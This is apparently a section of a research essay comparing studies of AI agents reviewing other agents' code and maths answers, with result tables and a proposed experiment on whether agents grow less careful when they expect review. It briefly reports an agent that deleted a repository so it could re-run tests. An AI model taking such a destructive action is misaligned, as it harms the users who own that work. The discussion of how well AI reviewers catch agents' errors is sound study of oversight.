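If agents check their own work badly, a firm can have another agent check it. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models judge 2,180 finished pieces of code, half of them wrong. The models were right 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Lenient reviewers accepted 77 to 95 percent of the wrong code, and strict ones rejected 41 to 58 percent of the correct code.

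*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) tracks what happened after each rejection. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad maths problems and got 52 right. Different reviewers then accepted or rejected the same 100 answers, and Flash-Lite had one chance to revise each rejected answer.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected, of 48 | Correct answers rejected, of 52 | Wrong answers repaired | Correct answers spoiled | Correct at the end |
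|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 52 |
| The same model | 41 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 58 |
| A mid-sized model from another company | 27 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 64 |
| A weak model that solves almost none of the problems | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52 |

The model reviewing itself found the most errors, but it also rejected a third of its own correct answers. Most of these rejections did no harm because the model gave the same answer when it returned to solving the problem, but it changed three correct answers to wrong ones. If it had done so for all 18 correct answers it rejected, the final score would have been 43, below the score with no review.

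Tanveer describes the work as a pilot. The gain from review by the other company's model is statistically solid, but the gain from self-review and the difference between the two gains are not. About 16 percent of the reviews from the other company's model were unreadable, and Tanveer counted these as acceptances.

The earlier sections' condition for when review makes the product worse assumes that somebody repairs every defect the inspector catches. Here, the same-model reviewer caught 85 percent of the wrong answers, yet the number of wrong answers fell only from 48 to 42, an effective catch rate of 12.5 percent. The effective rate for the other company's model was 25 percent. At 12.5 percent, users are worse off if the agent's errors rise by more than a seventh, for example from 48 to 55 in 100. At the 80 percent typical of factory inspectors, errors would have to rise fivefold. If agents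 do take less care when they expect a review, users would be hurt mainly where the reviewing agents are weak.

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more favourable picture of separate reviewers. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions and decides when its work is finished. The paper compares 17 ways of organising checks, with seven coding models, on parts of two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and SWE-bench Verified (real software faults). Left to themselves, the agents made a recognisable check after only 6 to 14 percent of their rounds of editing, before starting the next round or ending the job.

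| Arrangement | Gain on Terminal-Bench, points | Gain on SWE-bench Verified, points | Cost relative to no added check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instruction to check the work | 3.3 | 3.9 | 1.08 and 0.94 times |
| Automatic refusal when the agent first says it has finished | 2.1 to 6.0 | 4.1 to 6.2 | 1.48 to 1.76 times |
| Separate critic that reports its findings | 5.9 to 9.5 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.00 to 1.25 times |

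The critic started in a fresh conversation, could run its own checks on the finished work, and reported what it found without changing anything. Using the critic worked better on average than asking the agent to check itself, and cost less than refusing the agent's first attempt. Results varied a lot, however. In one run, an agent told to check its work deleted a repository so it could test again, then failed a task it had passed without that instruction.

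These gains were all measured after the agent had revised its work. Fewer defects escaped, but the studies don't show whether expecting a critic made the agent's first attempt better or worse. The researchers varied what the critic saw and when the checks happened, but not what the agent expected.

The two sets of results on reviewing agents conflict less than they seem to. Cuadron and Gupta tested reviewers on code that an agent had already submitted as finished, half of which was wrong in ways the agent had missed. The critics in the other set saw everything, including mistakes that were easy to find. Cuadron and Gupta's reviewers gave a verdict, while the critics reported findings, and an agent can ignore a mistaken finding. Tanveer's problem-solver did so 15 times out of 18. A reviewer that is often wrong can be useful under those conditions.

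The larger study gives mixed support for always buying a reviewer from a different company than the coding model, as Tanveer's pilot might suggest. Its critic was always Qwen3.7-Plus, from Alibaba, which employed most of the researchers. On Terminal-Bench, the critic raised the scores of the two Qwen coding models by an average of 12.6 points and those of the other five by 5.7. On SWE-bench Verified, the Qwen models gained less than the others, 2.6 points compared with 6.5. The Qwen models gained from nearly every kind of check on Terminal-Bench, so they may simply have had more room to improve on those tasks.

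Some critics also saw the agent's own claims about its work, like a second nurse who already knows what answer to expect. On Terminal-Bench, critics who worked from the task alone did about a point better than those who saw the claims. On SWE-bench Verified, critics without the claims did 1.5 points better when they saw only the code changes, but 2.2 points worse when they also saw a record of how the agent had worked. If seeing the claims biases a critic, the effect is small.

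### A direct test of the care claim for agents

Of these studies, Shehata and Li's experiment with a single silent auditor comes closest to testing the care claim. But it used a puzzle that gave the model nothing to run or test, and it counted only right and wrong answers. A better experiment would use real coding tasks and change one sentence of the prompt.

Every agent would get the same tasks under three prompts. The first would not mention a later check. The second would say that another agent will review the code before anyone uses it, and the third would say that a person will. The experimenter would count how many tests the agent runs on its own work, and would use hidden tests to find the defects in the code before anyone reviews it. Comparing the second and third prompts would show whether it matters who the reviewer is, as it does for people who have to justify their judgments.

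Gloaguen and colleagues raised GPT-5.4 mini's score from 36.5 to 88.5 percent by changing the instruction, so the prompts need careful wording. The prompt that doesn't mention a reviewer should contain a neutral sentence of the same length, and each prompt should come in several phrasings. Otherwise the agents might only be responding to the word "review".

The experiment is feasible. If agents fail 25 percent of the tasks, about 1,250 tasks per prompt give a good chance of detecting a rise to 30 percent. Fewer are needed if every agent does every task under all three prompts. The tasks could come from the 5,600 requests with hidden tests that Cuadron and Gupta have published.

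The two counts are more useful together. If agents run fewer tests but hand over no more defects, they have given up a check that was worth little, and the firm has saved some computing. If they run as many tests but hand over more defects, the loss is one that a log of commands does not show, as it was for the people who searched circuit boards after a robot. Some prompts could also state how good the reviewer is, for instance that it finds 30 or 95 percent of errors. If agents tested less as the stated figure rose, the result would look much like what happened to Hendrickson's developers.

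An experiment on prompts would miss anything that agents learn in training. To test for those effects, a laboratory could train two copies of a model on the same tasks with the same reviewing agent, scoring one copy's work before the review and the other's after it. It would then test both copies without a reviewer. If the copy scored after the review handed over more defects, the review would have made it less careful during training, and rewriting its instructions might not fix that.
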